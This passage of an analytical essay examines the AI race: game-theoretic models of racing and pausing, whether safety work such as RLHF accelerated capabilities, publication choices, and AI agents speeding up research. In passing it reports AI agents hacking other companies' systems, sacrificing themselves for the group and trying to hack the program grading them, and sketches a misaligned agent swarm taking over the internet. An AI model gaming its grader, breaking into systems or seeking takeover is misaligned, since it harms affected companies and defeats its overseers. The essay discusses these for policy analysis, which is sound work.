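They also found that information can make the race more dangerous. For the two teams that were perfectly safe when they knew nothing, the chance of disaster rises to 33% if each learns its own capability, because a team that finds it is weak cuts safety to stay competitive. If each also learns the other's capability, the chance is about 42%. The stronger team then always wins, but it can be only as careful as its lead allows. If it took more care, the weaker team would find it worthwhile to take risks to overtake it. When the two are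 nearly level, the winner takes almost no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues found that it is generally dangerous for teams to know how close their rivals are to winning, although when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only about itself. The main result is a problem for anyone who hopes to build trust through openness. Developers in an assurance game need to know that their rivals are holding back, but an inspector who reports this may also reveal how close those rivals are to winning.

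### If somebody is bound to build

A more recent model, from Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), seems to contradict Grace. It considers two players close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people do. Suppose the AI is safe with probability *π*, in which case it is worth *V* to whoever deploys it first. If it is unsafe, each player loses *D*. The leader also pays an investment cost, *I*, and in the simplest case the follower wins nothing.

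The leader's payoff is *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the follower's is −(1 − *π*)*D*. The expected loss from disaster is the same for both, so it doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. A player prefers to lead whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however large *D* is.

Deployment is worth its risks to the leader only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because players in it rush to deploy something they expect to make them worse off. For example, if the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, the investment costs 10 and a disaster would cause a loss of 100, players rush once the prize exceeds 20, but deployment is worth the risk only if the prize exceeds 120. If the loss from disaster is 1,000, the second threshold rises to 1,020 while the first stays at 20.

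Tan concludes that the prospect of a worse disaster does not deter anyone from racing. According to his paper, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found the opposite in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, where joint restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan explains that the results differ because they studied players who have not yet decided whether to race, while he assumes that the rival is already racing.

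Tan differs from Grace in the same way. He compares the two payoffs in the column of her table where the other player builds. The harm from a disaster cancels out there too, which is why making it ten times larger left the 90% boundary where it was. The size of the harm matters only if the other player might hold back, a possibility Tan leaves out. His result describes a developer that is sure its rival is about to deploy well, but it doesn't support his further claim that voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work, because such agreements are meant to change whether rivals hold back.

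Developers may also create the situation Tan describes. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

Tan's most useful addition is the "saviour premium", the extra benefit of leading for developers who think they are safer than their rivals. It equals *D*, the harm from a disaster, multiplied by the difference between the two chances of success. If *D* is 100 and a company thinks its own AI is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe, leading is worth an extra 10 to it. The premium grows with the size of the disaster, so the people most afraid of AI can have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan names Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples. Each can act on the belief that he is the safest, even though they can't all be right.

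One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. With the figures above, promising the loser about 45% of the winnings would stop players from deploying until it was worthwhile for both together. Another is to make developers deposit a large sum, which they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice the cost of the disaster, which Tan admits nobody could pay if the disaster were global ruin. He also expects monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from finishing, but to make a developer speed up when it learns that its rival is close.

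### Whether a careful developer should stop alone

In August 2026 the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving said that it was not rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier company. He had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and had been chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. "We are not in a Prisoners Dilemma," he wrote, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Irving said that the situation was very dangerous and that if one person or company stopped, others would find it easier to stop too.

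Irving combines two arguments that can succeed or fail separately. If the danger is great enough, a developer should stop even if nobody follows, as in Grace's suicide race. Irving adds that this conclusion isn't obvious and depends on how great the danger is. On Grace's original numbers, the chance of disaster would have to be above 90% for it to hold, and few people at the companies would put it that high.

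Irving's other argument, that stopping would lead others to stop, requires much less pessimism. In Grace's tables the players choose at the same time, so neither can influence the other. If one player stops first and the other can see it, the second does best to stop too if they are in an assurance game, but to build if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. So setting an example can work only if Irving is right about which game this is and his rivals agree with him.

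Stopping first can be the better choice even if your rival probably won't follow. If your rival is certain to build when you do, then with Grace's payoffs, stopping first is better when the chance that the rival follows is greater than 0.9 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of disaster. At a 50% chance of disaster, that threshold is 40%. If disaster is ten times as bad as losing the race, about 7% is enough. With several rivals, the threshold applies to the chance that all of them stop.

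Anthropic has argued that not enough developers would follow if one paused. In June 2026 the company said that a pause by one developer would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation needed, according to Quartz (2026). It said that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

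These conditions describe the goal well, but they don't rule out one company going first to bring it closer. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a LessWrong post written in reply, proposed that Anthropic stop work on capabilities for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify this, and ask other companies to join. Altman and Hassabis had both said something like "if the others stop, we would stop too", and the post's author doubted that anyone else could catch up much in three months. Restraint by one company had also got a government's attention. The author recalled that when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute.

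A commenter answered that a unilateral pause can be tried only once, can't be undone, and is very unlikely to spread. Another doubted that the company's revenue would survive it. One reader worried that Musk's xAI might take the lead without testing its models thoroughly, but another doubted that xAI was close to the lead, because it was selling so much of its computing power to Anthropic.

A three-month pause would set a company back less than Grace's tables suggest, since a company that resumes work hasn't lost the whole race. But a rival that knows when the pause will end can wait it out. The Mythos case is encouraging about governments but is weak evidence about competitors, who would have to give something up themselves. *A frontier AI company should shut down* therefore recommends a much stronger signal, in which one company, no matter which, closes and announces that it does not want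 to build "the thing that kills us all". A shutdown would be harder to dismiss as a marketing stunt, but if nobody followed, it would permanently remove a careful company.

No company paused after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, the best-known attempt to get developers to stop. Lawfare attributes this to the companies' lack of confidence that the others would follow. If so, they were in an assurance game, in which each would pause if it were confident that the others would too. But the letter's failure does not settle which game they are in, because they would also have carried on if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, or if they thought, as Amodei did, that the models of 2023 were not dangerous.

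When 80,000 Hours asked Irving in an interview whether a developer should slow down unilaterally, he said, "I think that's hard." But he thought a slowdown would require fewer than ten people to agree: the heads of the companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. He thought one company taking a stand could bring that agreement a lot closer. He said that none of the chief executives wanted to hear this, and that their argument for slowing down only together had some merit but was also "very convenient".

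Mowshowitz did not yet agree that everyone should stop, but he was much less sure of this than he had been two weeks earlier, before more came out about how OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He also quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who says the leading companies feel locked into a prisoner's dilemma. The companies may be wrong about that, but expecting the others to build can be enough to keep each of them racing.

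A visible, temporary pause by a leading company looks more defensible than its critics allow, provided that the company has few rivals and they share its view of the danger. If even one capable rival disagrees about the danger, the pause looks much harder to defend.

### What the models leave out

Trust is harder with more rivals. With Grace's original payoffs and a 50% chance of disaster, holding back is the better choice if you are 90% confident that a single rival will do the same. If you have four rivals, are 90% confident in each, and think their decisions are independent, the chance that all four hold back is only 66%, which is below the 80% you need.

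Grace's small games also assume that the chance of disaster is the same however many players build. If instead it is 30% when one developer builds without pressure and 95% when two race, building alone is worth 3 and joining a race is worth −10.5, slightly worse than letting the rival win. Each player then wants to build only if the other does not. This is a game of chicken, in which the danger comes from both players expecting the other to give way. In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace listed whether more racers raise the danger among the things that could change the game, along with how much safety going slower buys and whether coming second is a small loss or a major disaster. She compared AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because they think they can do it more carefully than someone else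 in the crowd.

Real developers also face this decision again with each new model. This can encourage cooperation, because a company that breaks an agreement this year may find that nobody cooperates with it next year. That threat won't deter a company that expects its next model to win the race outright. Players also have more than two options. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that both sides end up sabotaging each other.

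Grace observes in Time that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most of us but can matter a great deal to the researchers and investors who hope for fame or money. Racing can therefore make sense for them even when it is a terrible bet for everyone else. She adds that people in such a race can often leave it by talking to one another, making commitments that others can observe, and asking governments to change the rules.

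## Whether safety research speeds up capabilities

In practice, safety and capabilities work overlap, although Grace's spreadsheet makes players divide their effort between them as if work on one never helped the other. A model that reliably does what its users ask is safer and also easier to sell. Some people who want AI to slow down therefore suspect that safety research has helped speed it up. Ngo makes this charge against the whole alignment community in essays from 2026.

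Differential progress means advancing safety relative to capabilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that people should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Many alignment researchers justify their work similarly, arguing that they can try to make safety arrive sooner even if nobody can slow AI down.

A capabilities externality is the speed-up in AI capabilities that safety work causes as a side effect. Similarly, better brakes make a train safer at any given speed but also let the railway run faster trains, so the passengers may end up no safer than before.

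A project can count as differential progress and still have a large externality. Suppose it advances safety by a year and capabilities by a month. The balance between the two has improved, but anyone who needed that month for other work, such as passing a law or preparing for cyberattacks, has lost it.

Safety researchers can speed up AI development in several ways. They can make models more useful, so that companies earn and invest more. They can publish insights that other people use to build better models. Those who join AI companies bring talent and a reputation for responsibility, which helps the companies recruit and deal with governments.

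### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it good at continuing a passage but not at following instructions. People then choose which they prefer from pairs of its answers. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. The same procedure can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or to write a better covering letter.

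Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, hoping to make AI safer. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he stood by that decision. He had never expected basic RLHF to be enough for very capable systems, because people can't always tell whether an action will turn out well, and a model might behave well only until it was able to do otherwise. But he thought researchers needed a working version before they could study its failures or persuade anyone that the failures were real. More ambitious proposals also build on RLHF, such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge.

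Christiano thought the effect on capabilities was small. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would increasingly have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable to them. In a footnote added long afterwards, he "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had accelerated AI by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI nearer by perhaps a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He placed himself among the hundred people who had accelerated AI most, but not the top ten.

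Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this very confusing. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. In the comments on Christiano's post, he estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. He had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled Christiano replying that if that were true, people who cared about capabilities would already be working on it.

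Christiano answered that ChatGPT took off because anyone could easily talk to it, and because most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, and that a version of ChatGPT trained only on good examples of dialogue would have had much the same effect.

Habryka and Christiano's disagreement shrank once they used the same definition of AI investment. Habryka was defining it broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano accepted that. He guessed that a lasting increase of that size would bring human-level AI one or two weeks nearer, and that the ChatGPT release as a whole had brought it one to four weeks nearer. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would shorten timelines three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because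 more of it was aimed directly at human-level AI. That would turn Christiano's one or two weeks into three to ten. They still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success to credit to RLHF.

OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 on good examples and another with RLHF, which allowed a rough test of how much RLHF added. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the difference was real but modest. Other commenters pointed out that the RLHF version might have had further improvements, such as different training data. In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney and was hostile to some of its users. One commenter thought Sydney was what a company gets from the next best method after RLHF, and called it "economically unviable". That would be strong evidence for Habryka's side if the account of Sydney's training were correct, but it was an outsider's guess. Microsoft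 also kept the chatbot running, at first by limiting the length of conversations, which is the sort of crude fix that Christiano had said could do a lot.

Later events support Habryka more clearly about ChatGPT than about RLHF. ChatGPT drew Google and Chinese investors into the race, so it changed who was competing as well as how soon human-level AI might come, and an estimate in weeks covers only the timing. Nearly every major developer went on to use RLHF or a similar method, including companies with little interest in safety. Christiano had predicted that they would want it, but by then they had also seen it work. From 2024, much of the progress in mathematics and programming came from a different kind of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a computer can check and doesn't need human ratings. RLHF was therefore not the main source of new capabilities for long, though the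 engineers who first made reinforcement learning work on language models probably made the later methods easier to develop.

RLHF also did not solve the alignment problem. In 2026, long after such training had become routine, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Christiano never claimed that RLHF would be enough, but he accepted that most of the benefits he described aren't real if training on human judgements can't work for powerful AI. In that case, RLHF would have done little except speed up capabilities. He thought the existing arguments made it plausible that models would learn to deceive their trainers, but did not justify being 90% confident of it rather than 50%. People who are already 90% confident have good reason to regret RLHF even if it sped up AI development by only a few days.

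He also objected more generally to holding such work back to delay AI. He thought leaving AI bad at doing what people want was like opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters reject new ones. He expected much of the lost progress to return later as a sudden jump, when people realised what models could do. A commenter replied that it would be better if everyone then agreed not to rush. The tax comparison works well for flaws that only annoy users, but less well for flaws that stop a company from giving a model control over something important.

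### Weighing safety against lost time

Another commenter thought Christiano's defence undermined itself, because either companies would have developed RLHF without him and his work had made no difference, or they would not have and it had done harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner or in a different way, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits.

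Suppose a new technique cuts the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points but brings dangerous AI one month nearer. Researchers and governments would have used that month to reduce the risk too, so the technique is worth developing only if the lost month would have cut the risk by less than 2 points. If the month would have cut it by half a point, the technique makes the world 1.5 points safer, but if the month would have cut it by 3 points, the technique makes the world 1 point more dangerous. People disagree about how much a month of preparation reduces the risk.

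Now suppose that other people might have found the technique without you.

| What happens without your work | Risk your work removes | Time your work costs | Worth doing if a month is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody finds the technique | 2 points | 1 month | less than 2 points |
| There is a 75% chance that somebody finds it at the same time and uses it in the same way | 0.5 points | 0.25 months | less than 2 points |
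| Companies find it at the same time but use it only to improve products | 2 points | none | any amount |
| Others get the same safety benefit without the speed-up | none | 1 month | nothing |
| Somebody finds it a year later, before dangerous AI arrives | 0.2 points | 0.25 months | less than 0.8 points |

In the last row, your work gives alignment researchers an extra year to build on the technique and companies an extra year of better products. The 0.2 points and the quarter of a month are guesses at the effects of that extra time.

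People often defend research by saying that somebody else would have done it anyway. This defence works when others would have caused the speed-up but not the improvement in safety. Christiano's argument is partly of this kind, since companies had commercial reasons to develop RLHF but much less reason to study how it would eventually fail. If the chance of somebody else finding the technique reduces the benefit and the harm by the same proportion, as in the second row, the work matters less but is worth doing in exactly the same circumstances.

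The same calculation gives an idea of how much RLHF had to improve safety to be worth the lost time. If losing a month adds half a point of risk, losing four days adds less than 0.07 points, and almost any useful result would make up for that. Losing three to ten weeks adds between about 0.35 and 1.15 points, which is a lot for a method that Christiano regarded as a first step to offset, although this range applies only if RLHF deserves all the credit for ChatGPT. The calculation also leaves out a harm that is hard to express in months. A product that starts a race can make developers less careful, which raises the chance of disaster even if dangerous AI arrives on the same date.

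### Whether to publish

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a trained network to work out how it produces its answers. That understanding might let them catch a model planning to deceive its users, but it may also show people how to build a better network.

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether findings in the field could advance capabilities faster than alignment. They concluded that there is no general answer, and that whether to publish depends mainly on how easily the work advances alignment compared with how much it could advance capabilities.

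One prompt for this debate was H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"), a language model design whose developers had drawn on interpretability research. Chan recalled in a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that people in AI safety had worried about H3 on Twitter, but he did not think it should change anyone's mind much. Other papers had credited interpretability for improvements, but he knew of no such improvement that had contributed to the best models or continued to help as models grew. He added that this record is weak reassurance, because so few improvements of any kind last that each case teaches little, and a single lasting one could have a very large effect.

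H3 later became a partial exception. It helped lead to Mamba, another design from 2023, which several developers now combine with more conventional parts in their language models. But H3's developers had mainly taken small test problems from interpretability research, so that research deserves only some of the credit.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, gives the field much more credit for improving models. It argues that sustained study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another, has led to many fundamental improvements. This conflicts with Chan's view less than it seems, because the essay counts informal analysis by people trying to build better models, whereas the dispute about publishing concerns safety research. But the essay also urges researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis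 to improvement. If they do, safety research will become harder to distinguish from capabilities research, and the small effect of past safety work on capabilities will be a poor guide to the effect of future work.

One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* thought people should hold back a result if they strongly suspect that it advances capabilities, as nuclear physicists once held back findings about graphite. But the commenter saw no reason for general caution about interpretability, which seems right for most of the field. Withholding results harms alignment research, because its researchers are scattered across universities, companies and non-profits and learn mostly from one another's papers. Sharing a risky result only with trusted colleagues is a compromise, but it favours people who already have the right contacts.

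By 2026 the harder question was how much companies should publish about their own progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that these conclusions depended on redacted material.

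Anthropic's reason is legitimate, and Hobbhahn and Chan had already discussed it. But it also coincides with the company's commercial interest, and removing the evidence leaves the public unable to check the most important information about how fast AI is improving. Review by an outside evaluator who has seen the evidence is a reasonable substitute for public scrutiny, as long as the evaluator is free to say what the company removed.

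OpenAI's researchers have faced the same choice. One of them shared the company's September 2026 data on automated research in a LessWrong post, *Research acceleration*, and asked readers which graphs it was good or bad for OpenAI to publish. The researcher hoped that society would use openness to govern competently. But rivals can read the graphs too, and Armstrong and his co-authors found that competing teams may take more risks when they know how close the others are.

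### Taking a job at an AI company

RLHF also shows how safety staff can advance capabilities without meaning to. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018 to train language models with human feedback, and the team had to build much of the software for working with such models. After Christiano took over, the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some members then started putting it into products, and that work became the job of a separate team. Habryka noted that Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded or joined, was the only other company with its own RLHF system when ChatGPT was released.

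Whether a company should be at the frontier is a separate question from whether someone should work there. A person choosing a job can assume the company will exist either way and ask what would change if they joined. The best argument for joining is that safety staff can influence how a company trains and tests its next model, while outsiders can only comment afterwards. Christiano expected most effective safety work to come from people working with systems close to being dangerous, because only such systems would show the important failures. If the applicant declined, somebody else would probably take the job. If that person would write the same code but keep quiet when the company skipped a safety test, a worried applicant can improve safety by taking the job instead, with almost no effect on the pace of development.

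The best argument against this reasoning is that it works for each applicant but not for all of them together. A company can replace one good researcher fairly easily, but not several hundred. If they all join because somebody else would have, together they give the company much of its ability to compete. A company may also create a post for an unusually good candidate, who then does work that nobody else would have been hired to do. Ngo and Zarkesh also both came to think that working at a frontier company had distorted their judgement.

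Some people lend a company much more credibility than others. Hiring a junior engineer will not make any investor or legislator trust it more, but Ngo expected Christiano's place on OpenAI's board to protect the company from criticism. A board member can also do more for safety, so the same appointment may do a lot of good and a lot of harm.

The kind of work probably matters more than the employer. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour has a much better case than someone who makes training cheaper and hopes to gain influence later. Irving's 2026 statement against working at frontier companies was about capabilities research and did not rule out safety jobs. The hardest cases are teams whose work on reliability goes straight into the next product. Large numbers of staff who are hard to replace can do harm, but they could also put pressure on a company together, as those who signed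 the July 2026 letter tried to do.

### Agents that can do both kinds of research

AI agents make it much harder to separate safety research from capabilities research. An agent that can propose a hypothesis, write the code to test it and interpret the result can do so for either purpose. In its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gives this as a reason to build an automated AI researcher, since it can also be an automated alignment researcher. But the company adds that it can't assume safety will keep pace. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay at the same time about the dangers of faster progress and called for a slowdown.

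Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes two experiments that allow a rough comparison. In one, agents worked on the open alignment problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power and 800 combined working hours, perhaps ten times as many hours as the humans had. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

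In the other experiment, Anthropic asks each new model to make a small AI training program run faster. A model from May 2025 made it about 3 times as fast, and one from April 2026 made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Agents can already do impressive safety and capabilities research when someone else sets the goal and decides how to score the work. Scoring is much easier for capabilities, where researchers can time a program, for example. There is no simple test of whether a model more intelligent than its supervisors is being honest with them. In the alignment experiment, the researchers could mark the agents' work because they knew the correct answers, but they won't know the answers to the problem they ultimately care about. This is a good reason to expect automation to help capabilities more than safety, unless companies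 deliberately favour safety or find better ways to measure it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the agents finished an estimated 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the rise may come from better choices. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement, but they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the company's most capable models. Codex was therefore helping with capabilities in the part of research where people had expected to keep an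 advantage.

METR's study is the best evidence that help from AI is already changing the speed of AI development. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated rate falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models.

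None of these figures shows how much faster alignment research is going. METR measured what models can do. OpenAI's September report sorts the agents' work into six stages, from deciding what to study to communicating the results, but alignment and capabilities research both go through all six, so the stages don't separate them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies report how they allocate computing power, and gives a snapshot of its own allocation. Such reports could eventually show how companies divide computing power between safety and capabilities, but the companies would have to agree on what counts as safety. That could be hard, since a company could honestly have listed RLHF under either heading.

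If agents doubled the pace of both alignment and capabilities research, the balance between them would stay the same, but legislators, courts and everyone else whose work agents didn't speed up would have half as long to respond.

Companies could instead reserve their best agents for alignment work, but an episode at OpenAI in August 2026 suggests that this alone might do little to slow capabilities. After the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, the number of chips doing reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other models onto the free chips, which offset about 85% of the fall. If a company reserved its best agents for alignment, its capabilities researchers could similarly carry on with slightly weaker ones, unless the company also limited the researchers' computing power.

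## What extra time would buy, and what delay would cost

Slower development makes AI safer only if people use the time well, so critics of pause proposals ask what anyone would do with it. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei says slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He now believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent them on alignment. He also wants more time for the public to debate how society should use AI.

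Amodei changed his mind for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he feared that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The second was the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

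In January, Amodei was still waiting for such evidence. A commenter on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate* quotes him as writing that much stronger action might become necessary, but only with "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". Asking for evidence before taking drastic action is reasonable, but by his own estimate the evidence came 6 to 12 months before AI could do enormous damage, which is less than the year or two he would like to gain.

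### What a pause in 2023 could have achieved

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter offered an answer to Amodei's question. It proposed that, during a six-month pause, companies and independent experts write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit, and that governments speed up work on regulators and liability law. Little of this work required models more capable than GPT-4.

Later that year Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar case for more time in *We're not ready*. He put the risk that AI would transform the world within a few years at more than 10%, and thought sufficient protection could not be ready by then. Companies might need years to learn to keep their models from being stolen, and nobody could predict when the breakthroughs needed for alignment would come. He would have paused AI development worldwide immediately if he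 could, but was less sure about a pause that only some developers joined.

Amodei's case against slowing in 2023 assumes that the time would have gone mainly to alignment research, and that such research needs capable models. Karnofsky's argument assumes that some protections take years to build, regardless of what current models can do. Both can be right, because auditors could have practised on GPT-4 in 2023 even though researchers had no swarm of deceptive agents to study. Amodei now wants outside evaluators in every company, and they would be better at the job if they had started three years earlier.

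The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would probably have achieved little. Governments rarely set up a regulator in six months, and a company can spend that long preparing its next large training run anyway. Legislators would also have had to act on a danger that no one could yet demonstrate in a model. But the limits of a six-month pause are not a good argument against a longer slowdown that gave institutions time to form.

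### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, makes a careful argument for slowing down AI development, which he calls capability restraint, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that at each stage of development, people have to make sure the systems they build next will not destroy humanity, and that they will fail if they don't have enough time. AIs can do most of this alignment work much faster than people, but the amount of time available still matters.

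Carlsmith thinks opponents of restraint often avoid this point. Some admit that in some realistic situations humanity survives only by slowing down, yet they reject slowing down altogether. He says their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in those situations.

He wants developers to meet a safety standard before each new stage, rather than take one long pause and then resume the race. Meanwhile, they would continue alignment research, much of it with AI. He rejects demands for a formal proof of safety or near-total agreement among experts, because the world faces other dangers while it waits. His argument shows that more time may be necessary, but he is much less sure that governments can provide it, and he fears that an international system strict enough to work could put too much power in a few hands.

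Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July 2026 letter, has said what he would do with the time. His list, which Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi, includes:

- much better methods for seeing what happens inside AI models
- well-funded independent auditors, with plenty of practice at overseeing AI companies
- automating alignment research and putting a lot of AI labour into ambitious alignment projects
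- a better science of how AI systems come to behave as they do
- much stronger ways to keep AI systems under control
- detailed investigations of individual incidents, some of them by outsiders
- ways to govern superintelligence
- protection against biological attacks and pandemics

Work on auditing, governance and pandemic protection did not depend on the models of 2026, which supports the people who wanted to start earlier. But automated alignment research and investigations of what agents have done wrong had to wait for capable agents, and this supports Amodei's position.

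Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think people are not intelligent enough to solve alignment, and would use the extra time to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. Copying human brains into software might be quicker with help from AI, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. People who agree that the danger is great may therefore want delays of very different lengths, since those who think only enhanced humans can solve alignment would find little use for the year or two that others value because they expect AI to help.

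### The jump that a ban can store up

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, raised the overhang objection in reply to Grace's 2022 essay. He argued that hardware and algorithms would keep improving while AI was slowed down, which would increase overhangs and make it easier for a future misaligned AI to take over. He compared this to an old joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

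Here is an example with made-up numbers. Suppose that each year, better algorithms let developers get six times as much out of the same computing power, and the computing power available to them triples. A government bans large training runs for one year but restricts nothing else. When the ban ends, a developer can train a model with 6 × 3 = 18 times the effective computing power of its last one.

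The ban delays more capable models by up to a year, but by that date AI is just as advanced as it would have been without the ban. The 18-fold increase then arrives in a single step instead of being spread over several models, so people lose the chance to find a problem in a slightly more capable model before it appears in a much more capable one.

The real jump would probably be smaller. Companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train large models, and researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. Carlsmith also cites an estimate that algorithms improve more slowly, with the computing power needed for a given result halving every eight months. At that rate, about 2.8-fold a year, the jump in the example would be between eight- and nine-fold instead of 18-fold.

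Other kinds of slowdown store up less. The table uses the same made-up numbers and assumes that everyone covered by a rule obeys it.

| Rule, for one year | Growth that developers use | Growth left waiting | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large training runs | none | 18-fold | better chips and algorithms |
| No increase in computing power | 6-fold | little | better algorithms on existing chips |
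| No research on better algorithms | 3-fold | little | larger training runs with known methods |
| New models may use at most 3 times the effective computing power of the last | 3-fold | 6-fold | developers outside the agreement |

Limits on chips are the easiest to enforce, but they become less effective as algorithms improve. If the leading developer paused, a rogue developer with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years at the rate of improvement Carlsmith cites. A developer with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the amount of computing power anyone may use without permission.

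Limits on research would deal with that problem, but inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research would be frightening in itself. Such limits could also stop useful safety work, since safety and capabilities researchers often study the same methods.

A limit on the size of the step between models prevents a jump only while the limit lasts. If the agreement collapses, developers can use all the stored growth at once. The limit also requires a way to measure the size of a step, and there is no settled way to do this. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay by felipecalerof, recommends rules that regulators can adjust as evidence comes in, and that slow developers most while they pass through the range of capabilities where safety work does the most good. Raising a limit gradually,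 as the *AI 2040* plan proposes, would fit this advice.

Samuel Hammond wants companies to create artificial gaps between AI models. Gaps used to occur naturally because people needed months to build each model, which gave researchers time to test the last one and other people time to strengthen their defences. If AI takes over all of AI research, Hammond expects leaps that once took three to six months to happen at least every 24 hours.

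Anthropic has promised that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Even over the six further generations of models that he assumes, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. The time gained may be less, because Anthropic's researchers can use the previous model in the meantime, so the promise is more valuable as a trial of the method than as a delay.

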